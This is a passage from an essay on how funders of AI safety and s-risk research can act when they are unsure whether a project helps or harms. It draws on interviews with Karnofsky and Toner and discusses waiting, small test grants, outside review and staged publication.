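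Even a weak constraint against doing harm would rule out a project whose odds of helping rather than harming are 51 to 49. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, counting harm just 5 percent more heavily makes the project unacceptable. A funder who accepted both the odds and the constraint would have to reject nearly all AI safety work, along with many other attempts to shape the long-term future.

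Karnofsky doesn't draw that conclusion and still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. When Wiblin asked about doubling all the work in the field, Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51 to 49, because individual mistakes partly average out.

How much the good and bad effects of projects average out depends on the number of independent projects. If each has a 51 percent chance of helping and all the effects are the same size, the helpful projects outnumber the harmful ones about 54 percent of the time with 100 projects and 98 percent of the time with 10,000. Research on threats has only a handful of projects, and their mistakes probably overlap, so its funders can't expect averaging to protect them much.

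Helen Toner described a related conflict in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in November 2025. Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, and a former OpenAI board member. Some people who fear catastrophe would like only a few companies to develop advanced AI, because a small group can coordinate more easily and is simpler to regulate. Toner understands this reasoning but warns that it would leave a few people in control of an extremely powerful technology, and that such concentrated control has usually gone badly in the past.

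Wiblin said that many remedies for loss of control over AI make concentration of power worse, and vice versa. Toner agreed but thought some measures help with both problems or at least do little damage. Toner's examples include openness from AI companies, technical expertise in government, better defenses against attacks, and a deeper scientific understanding of how AI systems work.

Advice about AI bargaining could run into the same conflict. Two AI systems may be easier to keep at peace than twenty, but a funder who promoted that conclusion might help two companies dominate the industry. Explaining why an AI system shouldn't rush into binding commitments has no such obvious drawback, because that advice applies however many systems there are.

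In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni uses both interviews to support his doubt that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of AI safety work without making an arbitrary choice. The interviews show that experienced people take this problem seriously, but they give little support for suspending judgment completely. Karnofsky still puts the chance of helping slightly above half, and Toner thinks some policies are clearly worth trying.

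### Conditions for safe intervention

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its response to this problem "strategic readiness". The aim, according to its *2025 Plans*, is to understand when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risks. The Center planned to forecast near-term AI progress, work through scenarios, and model what an intervention would do in each. It hoped to identify conditions under which it should act.

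By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had developed tools for judging whether its work would reduce s-risks or make things worse. It had also studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. For 2026, it planned to look for conditions in which it could safely put its proposals into practice, and for events that would indicate when to do so.

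Conditions seem more useful here than a single verdict on a project. For example, a funder might support a proposal to give AI systems a fallback method of bargaining only if:

- tests show that the systems don't make bolder demands when they know about the fallback;
- this remains true when the other side doesn't use the method;
- the developer can remove the feature if later tests go badly.

If the first test failed, the funder would know what to fix. With an overall estimate of −3 to +5, it would not.

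These conditions are only illustrations. The Center has published the distinction between outcome and implementation robustness, but it says that "much of this research remains non-public". It may have good reasons, since a detailed account of how to make a safeguard backfire could help someone do so. But outsiders can't tell whether the Center's own conditions are strict or have ever led it to drop a project, so a donor who relies on those conditions is trusting the small group whose work the conditions are supposed to check.

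The Center's task is also narrower than the one DiGiovanni considers hopeless. Its researchers can find out whether a proposal reduces s-risks without comparing all of the proposal's good and bad effects on the future. There may still be causes of s-risks that nobody has thought of, so the narrower goal reduces the problem of unawareness but doesn't remove it.

### Four ways to make mistakes less costly

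A funder who can't tell whether a grant would do more good than harm can try to limit the damage if the grant turns out to be a mistake.

| Approach | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The funder expects to learn something soon | Others may act, or lock in bad decisions, in the meantime |
| A small, reversible grant | A cheap test could change the decision | The funder can take back money but not knowledge |
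| Outside review | The team shares blind spots | More people learn about hazardous findings |
| Staged publication | Defenders need time to prepare | Nobody can undo a stage once it is public |

A funder gains nothing by waiting unless new information arrives, though waiting looks cautious, especially to someone who thinks allowing harm is less bad than doing it. Karnofsky warned that in policy, keeping options open for a government is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power to use them. Waiting has a similar drawback here, since developers may make decisions in the meantime that rule out surrogate goals. A funder that waits should name the result it is waiting for and set a date to reconsider.

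A small grant can produce that result. For the project worth somewhere between −3 and +5, suppose a grant worth 0.25 points would pay for a test that shows which extreme is right. A funder who followed the test's result would lose 0.25 if the pessimists were right and gain 4.75 if the optimists were. If the test were wrong one time in five, the averages would be −0.85 and +3.75. The sign still depends on who is right, but the average loss if the pessimists are right is much smaller than 3.

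These figures assume that the test itself is harmless. That assumption probably holds for an experiment that gives AI models existing papers about commitment and measures how they bargain. It does not hold for a pilot project to build a new commitment device, because the team might succeed and would then know how to build the device even if the funder cancelled the rest of the grant.

Outside reviewers are most useful when they think differently from the researchers. Toner values working mostly with people from outside the AI safety community because they don't share its assumptions. Such reviewers might notice an effect on ordinary extortion that specialists in superintelligence had overlooked. But they can't warn about possibilities that nobody has imagined.

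Staged publication, such as telling affected developers first, gives defenders a head start. Toner proposes something similar for dangerous AI capabilities. Toner doubts that anyone can stop these capabilities from spreading for long, because they soon become cheap to reproduce. Toner would instead make society more resilient during the "adaptation buffer", the time between seeing that a capability will become widely available and when it does, but concedes that this buffer may be too short.

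Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time to build a defense. A funder could pay for that work alongside the research and make it a condition of the grant that publication waits until an independent team has tested the defense.
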